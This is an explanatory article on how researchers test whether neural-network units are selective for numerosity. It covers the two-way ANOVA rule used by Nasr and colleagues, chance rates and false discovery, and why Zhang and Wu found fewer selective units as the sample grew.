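# Statistical tests for concept-selective units in neural networks: sample size and untrained controls

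## What it means to call a unit selective for a concept

Neuroscientists call a neuron selective for a concept, such as a face or a number, when its activity changes with that concept and holds steady when other things change. Researchers on artificial neural networks have borrowed both the term and the statistical test for it. In the best-known case, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to name the main object in a photograph, with no training on number. They then gave it images of dots and reported that some of its units were tuned to numerosity, the number of items in a set. Some units responded most to two dots, others to six.

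Newborns and wild animals can roughly judge number. Nasr and colleagues reported that a network modelled on the visual system acquires number units from object recognition alone, and concluded that this ability may need no special machinery of its own. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, reject the finding but agree that, if true, it would matter a great deal to machine learning and cognitive science. It also matters to anyone who explains networks by their units. Such explanations usually start by finding a unit that responds to a concept and naming the unit after it, then build an account of the network from many such names. The rest of the account depends on those names, so it can be wrong from the start if the test used to assign them is poor.

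### Units, layers and weights

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers, each of which computes new values from those in the layer before. A unit is one of these values, and for a given image it has a single activation, or response. To compute it, the network multiplies each of the unit's inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights determine what the unit responds to. The network of Nasr and colleagues rescales the sum before applying the function, which turns every negative value into zero.

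Image networks rely mostly on convolutional layers, where each unit takes its inputs from a small patch of the layer below. The layer applies each set of weights, called a filter, at every position, and the resulting grid of responses is a feature map. A unit is one position in one feature map. The last convolutional layer in the 2019 network has 768 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions, or 37,632 units. The 49 units in each map share one of the layer's 768 filters, so a count of selective units can include the same filter up to 49 times.

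Before training, a program sets a network's weights to random numbers. Nasr and colleagues started from such weights and ran about 1.2 million labelled photographs through the network ten times, in batches of 256. After each batch, the training procedure shifted the weights slightly in the direction that would reduce the network's errors. An untrained network still has its random starting weights. It converts images into responses by the same steps as a trained one, but no data have shaped its weights.

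### A method from single-neuron recording

The test for number units comes from experiments on monkeys. In *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*, Nieder and Merten (2007) trained two rhesus monkeys to look at a display of 1 to 30 dots for half a second, remember the number for another second, and release a lever when a later display had the same number of dots. Electrodes recorded 519 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, during the task.

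A neuron that responds to the total area of the dots will usually respond differently to twenty dots than to two, even if number itself has no effect on it. The monkeys therefore also saw control displays, in which the total area of the dots or their density stayed constant. A family of images built to hold certain visual properties constant is called a stimulus set. Nieder and Merten called a neuron numerosity-selective if its firing rate differed significantly across numerosities but not between standard and control displays, and if the effect of number did not depend significantly on the kind of display. Of the 519 neurons, 150 met these criteria while the first display was on the screen. The tuning curve of such a neuron, its mean response plotted against the number of dots, rises to a peak at the neuron's preferred numerosity and then falls.

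These monkeys had practised judging number, so practice might have created the tuning. Viswanathan and Nieder (2013), in *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"*, trained two other monkeys to match displays by the colour of the dots, a task in which number was irrelevant. When later tested on number, the monkeys performed at chance, yet about a tenth of the 506 recorded neurons were selective for numerosity by a similar rule. The network experiment has the same design, with object recognition instead of colour matching.

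Recordings of this kind yield few trials, because an animal works for only so long. In *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, recording from a neuron went on until the monkey stopped working, and any one combination of stimulus and hue came up between 0 and 15 times. Researchers usually set a minimum and discard neurons that fall short of it, and the minimum varies a good deal:

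- A crow study, *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, kept neurons with as few as three correct trials per condition.
- *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, a monkey study from 2026, asked for five per condition.
- *Representation of the Numerosity 'zero' in the Parietal Cortex of the Monkey* asked for 23 correct trials per numerosity, pooled over stimulus types.
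- Viswanathan and Nieder asked for 30 presentations per numerosity, again pooled.

None of these limits applies to a network, because a program can draw any number of dot images and the network does not tire. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless matched their number of images to the monkey experiments. A neuron's response varies from one showing of an image to the next, whereas a network with fixed weights responds identically every time. All the variation among a unit's responses to, say, six dots therefore comes from differences between the images, such as the dots' positions and sizes.

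### The vocabulary of significance tests

Suppose a commuter takes the bus on some days and cycles on others, in both dry weather and rain, and records how long each trip takes. The record has two factors, vehicle and weather, and each of their four combinations, such as bus in the rain, is called a cell. The main effect of vehicle is the difference in mean time between bus and bicycle, averaged over both kinds of weather. If rain adds ten minutes to the bus trip and nothing to the bicycle trip, the effect of weather depends on the vehicle, which statisticians call an interaction. The two-way analysis of variance, or two-way ANOVA, tests for both main effects and the interaction. In the number studies, the two factors are numerosity and stimulus set.

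Over a few days, the two vehicles' mean times will differ somewhat, if only through luck with traffic lights. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the choice of vehicle had no effect. A result is significant when its p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, which is 0.01 in the number studies. When no real difference exists, about one test in a hundred will still be significant at this threshold, and such a result is called a false positive. Viswanathan and Nieder checked this rate by randomly assigning their recorded responses to numerosities and repeating the test 506,000 times, and 1% of the tests were significant.

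A false-positive rate of 1% is a small risk when testing a single neuron, but in a layer of 37,632 units whose responses were unrelated to number, about 376 would still show a significant effect of number.

Suppose the bicycle really is two minutes faster, and trip times for each vehicle have a standard deviation of four minutes. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation, or 0.5. It doesn't change with the number of trips the commuter records, but power, the probability that the test detects the difference, depends heavily on that number. With five trips by each vehicle and a threshold of 0.01, a standard t-test (the two-group counterpart of the ANOVA) would detect the difference about 3% of the time. With a hundred trips by each, it would do so about 82% of the time. So a commuter who finds no significant effect of rain after five trips in each kind of weather still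 has very little evidence about whether rain affects the trip time.

### Four claims in one label

A researcher who calls a unit a number detector may mean up to four things, namely that the unit's response varies with numerosity, that it varies with nothing else the researcher tested, that training gave the unit this property, and that the network uses the response. Each claim needs its own evidence, but writers often move from one to the next without it.

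The evidence that a unit's response varies with numerosity is a reliable difference between its mean responses to different numbers of dots, measured with varied images at each number. The result should also hold on held-out images, which were not used to select the unit. This matters most for the preferred numerosity, because any set of noisy averages has a highest one, so every unit that responds at all will appear to prefer some number. Nieder and Merten addressed this by randomly splitting the trials in half and comparing each selective neuron's preferred numerosity between the two halves.

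It is much harder to show that a response varies with nothing else. Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021), in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, point out that area, perimeter and density naturally change along with number. They cite an experiment in which bees were trained by conventional methods to discriminate number, but further controls showed that they were relying on such continuous quantities. An experimenter also cannot control for everything. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, explain that the number of stimuli needed to cover every combination of properties grows exponentially with the number of properties. Six properties with ten levels each make a million combinations. Experiments therefore explore only a few properties, and we don't know how a neuron responds to changes in the others.

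Even when an experimenter varies a property, a non-significant result cannot by itself establish that the property's effect is absent or negligible. That requires enough images to detect an effect large enough to matter, and an estimate showing that the actual effect is smaller. Researchers in this field tend to claim more than their tests establish. *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses in the crow telencephalon* uses the two-factor ANOVA to find neurons "solely activated by abstract numerosities", but the test shows only that number had a significant effect and that the difference between standard and control displays did not.

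Testing only the trained network cannot show whether training caused the selectivity. Nasr and colleagues suggested that number selectivity can arise as a by-product of exposure to natural images. Evidence for that claim has to include a network of the same design without that exposure, given the same test with the same test images. Zhang and Wu made this comparison and reported that units in untrained networks also pass. If untrained units pass, training may still change how many units pass or how sharply they are tuned, but it cannot be the reason such units exist at all.

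Whether a network uses a unit's response depends on what happens downstream of the unit. One common approach is to train another system to read out the responses. Nasr and colleagues fed the responses of their number units into a second, small network and trained it to judge whether two dot images held the same number of dots. Success at such a task means that the responses carry information about number that another system can learn to extract. It doesn't show whether the original network, which never had to judge number, extracts that information. For a network that names objects, a test of use would measure whether its number units help it name them.

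Nasr and colleagues also compared the units' responses on correct and incorrect judgements, as Nieder and Merten had done with neurons. A weaker response on incorrect trials would be expected if the judgement depends on the unit, but a difficult image could also weaken the response and cause the mistake without one leading to the other.

Intervention is more direct. In animals, researchers can silence a region with a drug and test whether behaviour suffers. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* applies this method to a fold of the parietal lobe that contains number neurons. In a network, the experimenter sets a unit's response to zero and measures the network's performance again. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports deleting units one at a time from AlexNet and VGG-19,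 two image-classification networks, and recording how each deletion changed the loss, the error measure that training reduces. To tie a change in performance to selectivity, the experimenter also has to delete non-selective units from the same layer, because removing almost any part of a network may do some harm.

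## How the two-way ANOVA labels a unit selective

Nasr and colleagues built a network with eight convolutional layers and five pooling layers, which shrink the grid of positions by keeping only the largest response in each two-by-two block. A small classifier at the end turned the last layer's responses into a probability for each of 1,000 object categories. After training, the network correctly classified 49.9% of 50,000 new photographs, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the classifier, showed images of dots to the rest of the network, and recorded the responses of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer.

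### The dot images

The images showed 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 dots, which makes sixteen numerosities. For each numerosity, a program drew seven images in each of three stimulus sets:

- In the standard set, the dots are circles with a radius of about 7 pixels. Their total area rises with their number, so thirty dots cover roughly thirty times the area of one.
- In the area-and-density set, the dots cover 1,200 pixels in total and lie 90 to 100 pixels apart on average, however many there are. Each dot therefore has to shrink as the number rises, from a radius of about 20 pixels for a single dot to less than 4 pixels for thirty.
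- In the shape-and-hull set, the items are circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles. Their convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around them, is a pentagon of constant circumference for numerosities above four. More items therefore have to fit into the same outline.

Sixteen numerosities and three sets make 48 cells, and seven images per cell make 336 images.

A unit that responds to total area should behave differently in the standard set than in the area-and-density set, and the ANOVA can detect that difference. The sets separate number less well from some other properties. The dots' total edge length, for example, grows by a factor of 30 from one dot to thirty in the standard set and by a factor of about 5.5 in the area-and-density set. A unit that responds to edges would therefore respond more to larger numbers in both sets, and only the difference in the rate of growth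 would distinguish it from a unit that responds to number.

### Splitting a response into parts

The ANOVA runs separately on each unit. It treats the unit's response y to an image as a sum of five parts:

y = mean + number effect + set effect + interaction + error

The mean is the unit's average response to all 336 images. The number effect is the unit's average response to a given numerosity minus that mean, and the set effect is its average response to a given stimulus set minus the same mean. The sum of the mean and the two effects predicts the average response in each cell, and the interaction is the actual average minus this prediction. The error is the response to one image minus the average of its cell.

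The network always responds identically to the same image, so the error comes entirely from differences between the seven images in a cell. Its size therefore depends on how the program draws the images. Varying the dots' positions and sizes more widely would usually increase the error, making a unit with the same average responses less likely to show any significant effect.

For each part of the model, the ANOVA adds up squared distances into a sum of squares. The general formulas appear in *Overview of the Two-way ANOVA*, a teaching handout, and for this experiment they become:

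| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 21 × the sum, over 16 numerosities, of (numerosity average − mean)² | 15 |
| Set | 112 × the sum, over 3 sets, of (set average − mean)² | 2 |
| Interaction | 7 × the sum, over 48 cells, of (cell average − numerosity average − set average + mean)² | 30 |
| Error | the sum, over 336 images, of (response − cell average)² | 288 |

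The degrees of freedom are the number of distances that can vary freely. The sixteen number effects must add up to zero, so any fifteen of them determine the last one. The interaction has 15 × 2 = 30 degrees of freedom, and the error has six for each of the 48 cells.

A mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, and the F ratio is the mean square of an effect divided by that of the error. If number has no effect on the unit, both mean squares estimate the error variance, and F will be close to 1. Otherwise, the mean square for number is larger on average, and the difference grows with the squared effects and the number of images per cell. In this design, a p-value below 0.01 requires an F ratio above about 2.1 for number, 4.7 for set and 1.8 for the interaction.

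### The three-part rule

Nasr and colleagues labelled a unit numerosity-selective if number had a significant effect on its response (p < 0.01) but stimulus set and the interaction between the two did not. They gave no threshold for the set and interaction tests, but Zhang and Wu restate the rule with p above 0.01 for both. Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) qualified.

The interaction test is necessary because a main effect is an average and can mislead. *ANOVA with Interaction*, a textbook chapter, recommends looking at the interaction first, and shows why with simulated crop yields for two kinds of seed and two fertilisers. In one simulation, each seed does better with a different fertiliser. Averaged over fertilisers, the seeds hardly differ (p = 0.18), although the choice of seed matters a great deal to a farmer using either one. In another, the seeds differ with only one of the fertilisers,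 yet the main effect of seed is very strong. Similarly, a unit that varied with number only in the standard set could show a strong main effect of number.

To be labelled selective, a unit must show strong evidence of an effect of number, but it meets the other two conditions unless there is strong evidence that it violates them. A small effect of stimulus set can therefore go undetected in a small sample. This matters for Zhang and Wu's finding that fewer units qualify as the number of images rises.

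### Two units worked by hand

The table illustrates the arithmetic with the responses of two invented units in a smaller experiment, which has two numerosities, two stimulus sets and three images per cell.

| Cell | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Two dots, standard | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Six dots, standard | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Two dots, equal area | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Six dots, equal area | 6, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 6 |

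Unit A has a mean response of 4.5. It averages 2.5 for two dots and 6.5 for six, each 2 away from the mean. Each numerosity has six images, so the sum of squares for number is 6 × 2² + 6 × 2² = 48. The averages for the two sets are 4 and 5, each 0.5 away from the mean, so the sum of squares for set is 6 × 0.5² + 6 × 0.5² = 3. Going from two dots to six adds 4 to the average response in both sets, so the interaction is zero. The three responses in each of the four cells are 1 below, equal to and 1 above the cell average, so the error sum of squares is 4 × 2 = 8.

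Number, set and their interaction each have one degree of freedom in this design, and the error has eight. The error mean square is therefore 8 / 8 = 1, and the F ratios are 48 for number, 3 for set and 0 for the interaction. A p-value below 0.01 requires an F above 11.3. Only number exceeds this (set has p = 0.12), so the test labels unit A selective. The unit's average response is still a quarter higher in the equal-area set, but twelve images are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

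Unit B responds to the total area of the dots. Every image in the equal-area set has the same total dot area as four standard dots, so the unit's average response there is 5 for both two and six dots. In the standard set, its average response rises from 2 for two dots to 8 for six. Over both sets, it averages 3.5 for two dots and 6.5 for six, so the sum of squares for number is 6 × 1.5² + 6 × 1.5² = 27. The two sets have the same average, so the set effect is zero. Each of the four cell averages differs by 1.5 from what the main effects predict, so the interaction sum of squares is 4 × 3 × 1.5² = 27. The error is the same as for unit A, so the F ratios are 27 for number, 0 for set and 27 for the interaction.

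Number has a highly significant effect on unit B, and stimulus set has none. Without the interaction test, unit B would have counted as a number unit, even though it measures area.

### How many units would pass by chance

Suppose that none of the 37,632 units responded to number or to stimulus set. Each would still have a 1% chance of a significant number effect, a 99% chance of no significant set effect and a 99% chance of no significant interaction. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0098, so about 369 units would be labeled selective. If Nasr and colleagues used the common threshold of 0.05 for set and interaction, about 340 would be.

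The actual count is nearly ten times as high, so chance alone does not explain it. Chance could still account for up to about a tenth of the 3,601 units, and the test cannot identify which ones. That share is larger where fewer units pass. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, applied the same rule to a trained AlexNet without correcting for the number of units. They labelled 5.7% of the units in its last convolutional layer selective, and a chance rate of 0.98% would be about a sixth of that.

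Multiplying the three probabilities is an approximation, because the F ratios of one ANOVA all divide by the same error mean square. Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden Multiplicity in Exploratory Multiway ANOVA*, explain that this makes the tests slightly dependent, but that the dependence disappears as the sample grows. It is negligible with 288 error degrees of freedom. They are mainly concerned with researchers who run a two-way ANOVA and report whichever of the three effects is significant. At a threshold of 0.05, this gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive when no effect is real. Almost half of the articles from 2010 that they checked in six psychology journals used an ANOVA with two or more factors, and only about 1% of those corrected for the multiple tests.

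That objection does not apply to the rule for number units, because only an effect of number qualifies a unit as selective. But applying the rule to tens of thousands of units at once, as researchers do, creates a different problem.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 37,632 units and an original threshold of 0.01, a unit would need a p-value below about 0.0000003. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole layer below 1%, but it discards many units with real, modest effects. Someone counting number-selective units can usually tolerate a few false positives if they are a small share of the total.

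Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a correction for cases like this. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. To keep it below 5%, a researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. The limit for the smallest p-value is 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the limit for the second is twice that, the limit for the third is three times that, and so on. The researcher then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and counts that result and all those before it as significant.

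Benjamini and Hochberg applied the procedure to fifteen comparisons from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. The Bonferroni limit was 0.05 / 15 = 0.0033, and three p-values fell below it. The fourth-smallest p-value, for a difference in deaths, was 0.0095. Its limit under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure was 4 × 0.0033 = 0.013, so that difference was also significant.

A quick estimate of the false discovery rate is the threshold times the number of tests, divided by the number of significant results. At a threshold of 0.01, the layer would produce at most about 376 false positives for number on average. If at least 7,527 units had shown a significant effect of number, the estimate would be below 5% and no further correction would be needed. Nasr and colleagues do not report how many units showed this effect, only how many remained after the set and interaction tests.

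The set and interaction tests can raise the proportion of false positives. Suppose 20,000 units vary with number strongly enough for the test to detect all of them, and the other 17,632 respond to nothing. About 176 of the unresponsive units will show a false effect of number, which is less than 1% of all the significant results. Many of the 20,000 will also vary with area or shape, and the set and interaction tests will remove them. The unresponsive units don't vary with area or shape either, so about 173 of the 176 will remain. If 3,601 units are left, nearly 5% of them are false. Correcting the number test therefore doesn't guarantee a given error rate in the final list. Correcting the set and interaction tests in the same way would be a mistake, because a stricter threshold makes it easier for a unit to show no significant effect.

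### Units that are not independent

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their procedure valid for independent tests, but the units of a convolutional layer are far from independent. The 49 units in each of the 768 feature maps share weights. Each unit takes its inputs from a five-by-five patch of positions, so two adjacent units away from the border share 20 of their 25 input positions. All units also receive the same 336 images. If the seven standard images of twenty dots happen to have an unusually crowded centre, the crowding can affect thousands of units together.

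Dependence between units makes the number that pass by chance less predictable, although the average remains 369. If all the units were independent, chance would nearly always produce a count within about 40 of 369. If the 49 units in each map were instead exact copies of one another, the layer would amount to 768 separate tests, and every chance success would add 49 units to the count. Chance alone would then typically produce about 100 to 640 units. Dependence between maps could widen this range further. A count of 3,601 is still well outside the range, but false positives could make up closer to a sixth of the count than a tenth.

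### What the test assumes about responses

The p-values are exact only if the errors are independent across images, have the same variance in every cell, and are normally distributed. The first condition holds here because the program draws each image separately, but the other two don't hold for many units.

Rectification turns every negative value into zero, and a unit whose responses include many identical zeros cannot have normally distributed errors. Just before rectification, the network of Nasr and colleagues rescales its sums to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the rescaled sums are spread evenly around zero, half of the responses will be exactly zero. The proportion may be higher or lower for dot images, which look nothing like the photographs used in training.

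The ANOVA also assumes equal spread across cells, which is a problem when a unit is at zero for all seven images in one cell but its responses vary in another.

How much this matters depends on the unit. A unit that outputs zero for all 336 images cannot pass, because every F ratio is zero divided by zero. A unit that responds to exactly one image cannot pass either, because all three F ratios equal exactly 1. A unit that responds equally to three images and to no others passes if the three images show the same number of dots and do not all come from the same stimulus set. If the three images were chosen at random, this would happen about 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.98% in the calculation above. A layer full of nearly inactive units would therefore produce far fewer than 369 chance successes. In more active units, however, unequal spread can push the rate above 0.98%.

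Rectification can also create an interaction. Suppose a unit's sum is −3 for two dots in the standard set, and that changing to six dots adds 2, as does changing to the equal-area set. The four sums are −3, −1, −1 and 1, with no interaction. After rectification the responses are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the number of dots now affects the response only in the equal-area set.

A researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by measuring the chance rate directly. To do this, the researcher shuffles the numerosity and set labels of the 336 images, using the same shuffle for every unit, and counts how many units pass. Repeating this many times gives a range of chance counts that reflects the zeros and the dependence between units. Nasr and colleagues did not report such a count.

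### Evidence beyond the count

As further evidence, Nasr and colleagues averaged the tuning curves of the 3,601 units by preferred numerosity, and each averaged curve rises to a peak and falls away from it. The curves come from the same images used to select the units, however, which by itself tends to produce a peak. Every numerosity had some units that preferred it, but 2,804 units (78%) responded most to six dots or fewer, and only 19 responded most to 22. Nieder and Merten had found in monkeys a similar excess of neurons that prefer small numbers.

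A third of the selective units peaked at an end of the range, 1,110 at one dot and 133 at thirty. Their tuning curves show only one side of the peak, so it is hard to tell a unit tuned to one dot from a unit whose response declines as dots are added. The distinction matters because several earlier models of number relied on summation units, whose response rises or falls steadily with number. Nasr and colleagues counted a unit as a summation unit if it peaked at one or thirty and a straight line explained more than half of the variation in its tuning curve. Only 0.5% of the units in the layer met this definition, and the researchers concluded that summation units play no important part.

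The definition is narrow, though. A unit whose response halves with every added dot keeps declining across the whole range, but a straight line explains only about a third of the variation, so the unit would count as tuned to one dot.

The shape of the tuning curves is better evidence that the network's units resemble neurons. In people and animals, the smallest detectable difference between two quantities grows in proportion to their size (the Weber-Fechner law), so 10 and 12 are about as hard to tell apart as 20 and 24. Consistent with this law, neurons tuned to larger numbers have wider tuning curves. The width of the network's curves also increased with preferred numerosity, with a correlation of 0.96. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances, the curves became more symmetrical and the correlation dropped to 0.20, which was not significant.

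With sixteen curves, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the widths may not be constant on the logarithmic scale. Two other compressed scales, the square root and roughly the cube root, fitted the curves as well as the logarithm did, so the data support a compressed scale but not specifically a logarithmic one.

The second network had a middle layer of 16 units and was trained to classify, from the selective units' responses, whether two images matched in number. When the numbers differed, one was 0.4, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.6 times the other. After training on 4,800 images, the network reached 81% accuracy on new images, where chance was 50%. Removing the summation units from the last three convolutional layers lowered accuracy to 77%. The study doesn't report accuracy for an equally large group of non-selective units, so it is unclear whether the units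 that passed the ANOVA carry more information about number than the rest of the layer.

Like animals, the second network confused nearby numbers more often than distant ones and, for a given difference, did worse with large numbers than with small ones. Both patterns fit a sense of number that follows the Weber-Fechner law. But a system that relied on the total length of the edges would probably make similar mistakes, because going from 28 dots to 30 also changes an image proportionally less than going from two to four.

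Finally, when the second network was wrong, the selective units' average response to their preferred numerosity was 91% of its level on correct trials (p = 0.019). Nasr and colleagues took this as a sign that the judgements depended on the tuning. In one sense the judgements had to depend on it, because the selective units were the second network's only input.

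## Why larger samples find fewer selective units

Nasr and colleagues used seven images per cell in their test. Zhang and Wu repeated it with samples ranging from 5 to 100 images per cell and found that fewer units passed as the sample grew, until none did. If the 3,601 units really were number detectors, more images should have strengthened the evidence for them.

### One test, three networks

In the first network, which was trained on object recognition, 9.6% of units had passed with seven images per cell. About 2% passed with 20 images, and none passed with 80. Zhang and Wu conclude that the network has no number sense and that the original result came from too small a sample. With 30 or 50 images per cell, too few units passed to produce most of the averaged tuning curves, although the units that preferred one, two or four dots still showed clear peaks. Zhang and Wu used the same sixteen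 numerosities as the original experiment, but later told their reviewers that they had also tested every number from 1 to 30, with consistent results.

The second network had the same design but was untrained, with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. On the original test images, 12.8% of its units (about 4,800) passed, more than in the trained network. Their averaged tuning curves resembled those of monkey neurons, and random weights drawn from a normal distribution gave similar curves. The share of units that passed also fell as the sample grew, until it was too small to support any claim about number. Zhang and Wu consider it absurd to find number units in a network that has learned nothing, and see this as further evidence that the analysis is flawed.

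For the third network, they kept the design but changed the task, training it to sort dot images into sixteen classes, one for each numerosity, with 200 images per cell from the same three stimulus sets. It classified 95.6% of new images of the same kind correctly. Of its units, 68.4% passed, and about 60% still did at 100 images per cell.

The researchers then tested the number-trained network on images whose items varied in size 50% more than in training. Accuracy dropped to 64.2%. The share of selective units now fell steadily as the sample grew, reaching zero at 100 images per cell.

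### Are 336 images too few for 37,632 units?

Zhang and Wu argue that the original 9.6% probably resulted from the small sample, because the layer has 112 times as many units as Nasr and colleagues had images.

The ANOVA runs separately on each unit, so its F ratios do not depend on how many other units the layer has. A larger layer therefore produces more false positives, but it does not raise the percentage of units that are false positives. If Nasr and colleagues had tested a random tenth of the layer, they would have found about 360 selective units instead of 3,601, and the share would still have been about 9.6%.

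Having far more units than images would matter in an analysis that used all the units together. A classifier with a separate weight for each of 37,632 units can nearly always be trained to sort 336 images perfectly, even if the labels are random. It would therefore have to be tested on new images to find out whether it had learned anything.

A small sample doesn't raise the ANOVA's false-positive rate. The threshold for F adjusts for sample size, so an unresponsive unit has the same 0.98% chance of passing at 5 images per cell as at 100. If chance had produced most of the selective units, their share would have been close to 1% at every sample size, including 7 images per cell.

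At 80 images per cell, Zhang and Wu found no selective units, which is fewer than chance would produce. If the units' responses had varied randomly from image to image, regardless of number and stimulus set, about 369 units would still have counted as selective. Nearly every unit in the layer, apart from those that hardly respond to dot images, must therefore have had a real effect that the test detected with the larger sample.

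### Passing by failing to find an effect

A larger sample makes real effects of number, stimulus set and their interaction easier to detect. This makes a unit more likely to meet the condition for number, but also more likely to fail the conditions for stimulus set and interaction.

Zhang and Wu do not report a power calculation. The following one applies the standard formula for ANOVA to their design, using an invented unit.

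Suppose stimulus set has a small effect on a unit's responses, with a variance equal to 1% of the error variance. If the responses within a cell have a standard deviation of 1, the unit's averages for the three sets might be 0.12 below its overall mean, equal to it, and 0.12 above it. With n images per cell, the F ratio for set then averages about 1 + 0.24n, which is 2.7 at 7 images per cell, 5.8 at 20 and 20.2 at 80. The threshold for significance stays close to 4.7.

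The F ratio varies from sample to sample, so a unit can fail even if its average F ratio is below the threshold. The chance of detecting the effect is about 16% with 7 images per cell, 59% with 20 and more than 99% with 80.

Now suppose that number also affects the unit, that the variance of this effect is 5% of the error variance, and that there is no interaction. The chance that the unit passes is approximately the chance of detecting the number effect, times the chance of missing the set effect, times the 99% chance of not detecting a false interaction.

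| Images per cell | Number effect detected | Set effect detected | Unit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 10% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 16% | 40% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% | 55% |
| 20 | 99% | 59% | 41% |
| 40 | over 99% | 93% | 7% |
| 80 | over 99% | over 99% | under 0.1% |

The unit is the same in every row. With very few images, it often fails because the test misses the effect of number. With more images, its chance of passing rises, then falls as the test begins to detect the effect of stimulus set. The share of selective units in a layer is the average of its units' chances of passing, so it can also rise before it falls. The number of images at which it peaks depends on how large the effects are.

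Small differences between the stimulus sets are enough to produce the whole decline that Zhang and Wu found. Suppose every unit that could pass had no interaction, a number effect strong enough for the test to detect at any of these sample sizes, and a set effect with a variance of 1.6% of the error variance, which means the sets differ by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The share of units that pass would then fall from 9.6% at 7 images per cell to about 2.1% at 20 and practically zero at 80. Real units differ from one another and many probably have interactions, so 1.6% is not an estimate for this network.

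Reporting the three tests separately at each sample size would be a more direct check. If this explanation is correct, the shares of units with a significant number effect, set effect, or interaction should each rise with sample size. Zhang and Wu report only how many units pass all three conditions.

### Why almost every unit fails in the end

A unit whose response depended only on number would pass about 98% of the time at any sample size with enough images to detect its number effect. However, the effect of stimulus set and the interaction between number and set would both have to be exactly zero. With sixteen numerosities and three sets, that requires 32 independent differences between averages to all be zero.

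A network trained on photographs seems unlikely to learn such a unit. The three sets differ in the size and shape of the items, so they produce different responses in the early layers. A later unit would have exactly the same average response to all three sets only if those differences in response cancelled out at every numerosity.

If they cancel out only approximately, the unit will fail the test once the sample is large enough. Power depends almost entirely on the number of images multiplied by the ratio of the effect's variance to the error variance. An effect a hundred times smaller than the 1% in the example is therefore as easy to detect with 8,000 images per cell as the original effect is with 80. A program could draw that many images quickly.

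The percentage of selective units therefore depends on both the network and the sample size. A layer in which 10% of units test as selective with seven images per cell may have no more number-related units than a layer in which 2% do with 20 images per cell.

The number-trained network kept most of its selective units at 100 images per cell, probably because of how it was trained. It had to give the same answer for six dots in all three stimulus sets, so any response to differences between the sets would tend to cause errors. Training would therefore reduce the set effects and interactions in many units. At 100 images per cell, a unit with a set effect of even 1% of the error variance would almost certainly fail the test, so the 60% that passed must generally have had smaller effects. The network had not learned to ignore sizes that were absent from its training, which would explain why the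 share of selective units fell to zero on the altered images.

### What the fall refutes

Zhang and Wu's result refutes the strict claim that the units respond to number regardless of the items' appearance. With enough images, the test shows that appearance also affects nearly all of the units.

The result does not show how large the effects of appearance are. With enough images, a unit whose number effect is fifty times its set effect would fail, and so would a unit whose two effects are equal, although the first would be a much better guide to the number of dots. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test, which can provide evidence that the effect is smaller than a stated limit.

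The layer may still contain information about number despite the fall in selective units. The best evidence for this comes from Zhang and Wu. On the altered images, where no unit passed at 100 images per cell, their number-trained network still chose the correct one of sixteen classes 64.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. It was correct on 95.3% of images with one dot, 88.3% with four, 61% with sixteen and 36.3% with thirty. Most of its wrong answers were close to the correct number. For 24 dots or more, roughly four neighbouring classes covered 85% of its answers.

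The researchers tested the last convolutional layer, which provides the input to the network's classifier. The information the classifier used to answer correctly must therefore have come from units that all failed the test for number selectivity.

For example, suppose one unit's response equals the number of dots plus their total area, on some suitable scale, and another unit's response equals the total area alone. With enough images, both units will fail the test because area differs between the stimulus sets. But the first response minus the second equals the number of dots, and a later layer can compute this difference with one positive and one negative weight.

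Neuroscientists call this a distributed or population code. The information lies in the combined responses of many units, none of which has to represent number by itself. Researchers look for such a code by training a simple classifier on the responses of the whole layer and testing it on new images. Zhang and Wu did not do this with the object-recognition network. They also do not discuss the matching task, which Nasr and colleagues' second network performed with 81% accuracy from the selective units' responses. Zhang and Wu's data therefore do not support their conclusion that the object-recognition network has no number sense.

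### What the reviewers said

Zhang and Wu presented their paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. All four reviewers accepted that the original analysis was flawed, and one also raised three objections that apply to both papers.

The reviewer's main objection was that number sense is an ability of the whole system, not a property of individual neurons. The reviewer saw no reason why a larger share of selective units should mean a better sense of number, and suggested training a linear probe, a classifier that adds up the weighted responses of a layer. In their reply, which NeurIPS published with the reviews, Zhang and Wu agreed that the brain and the network might both use a distributed code. They promised to make this point in the final version and to examine all the layers, not just the last, but the published paper does neither.

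The same reviewer noted that the paper did not correct for multiple comparisons, and estimated that about 1% of the selective units were probably false positives. But the 1% applies to all the units tested, so false positives could make up about a tenth of the units found selective.

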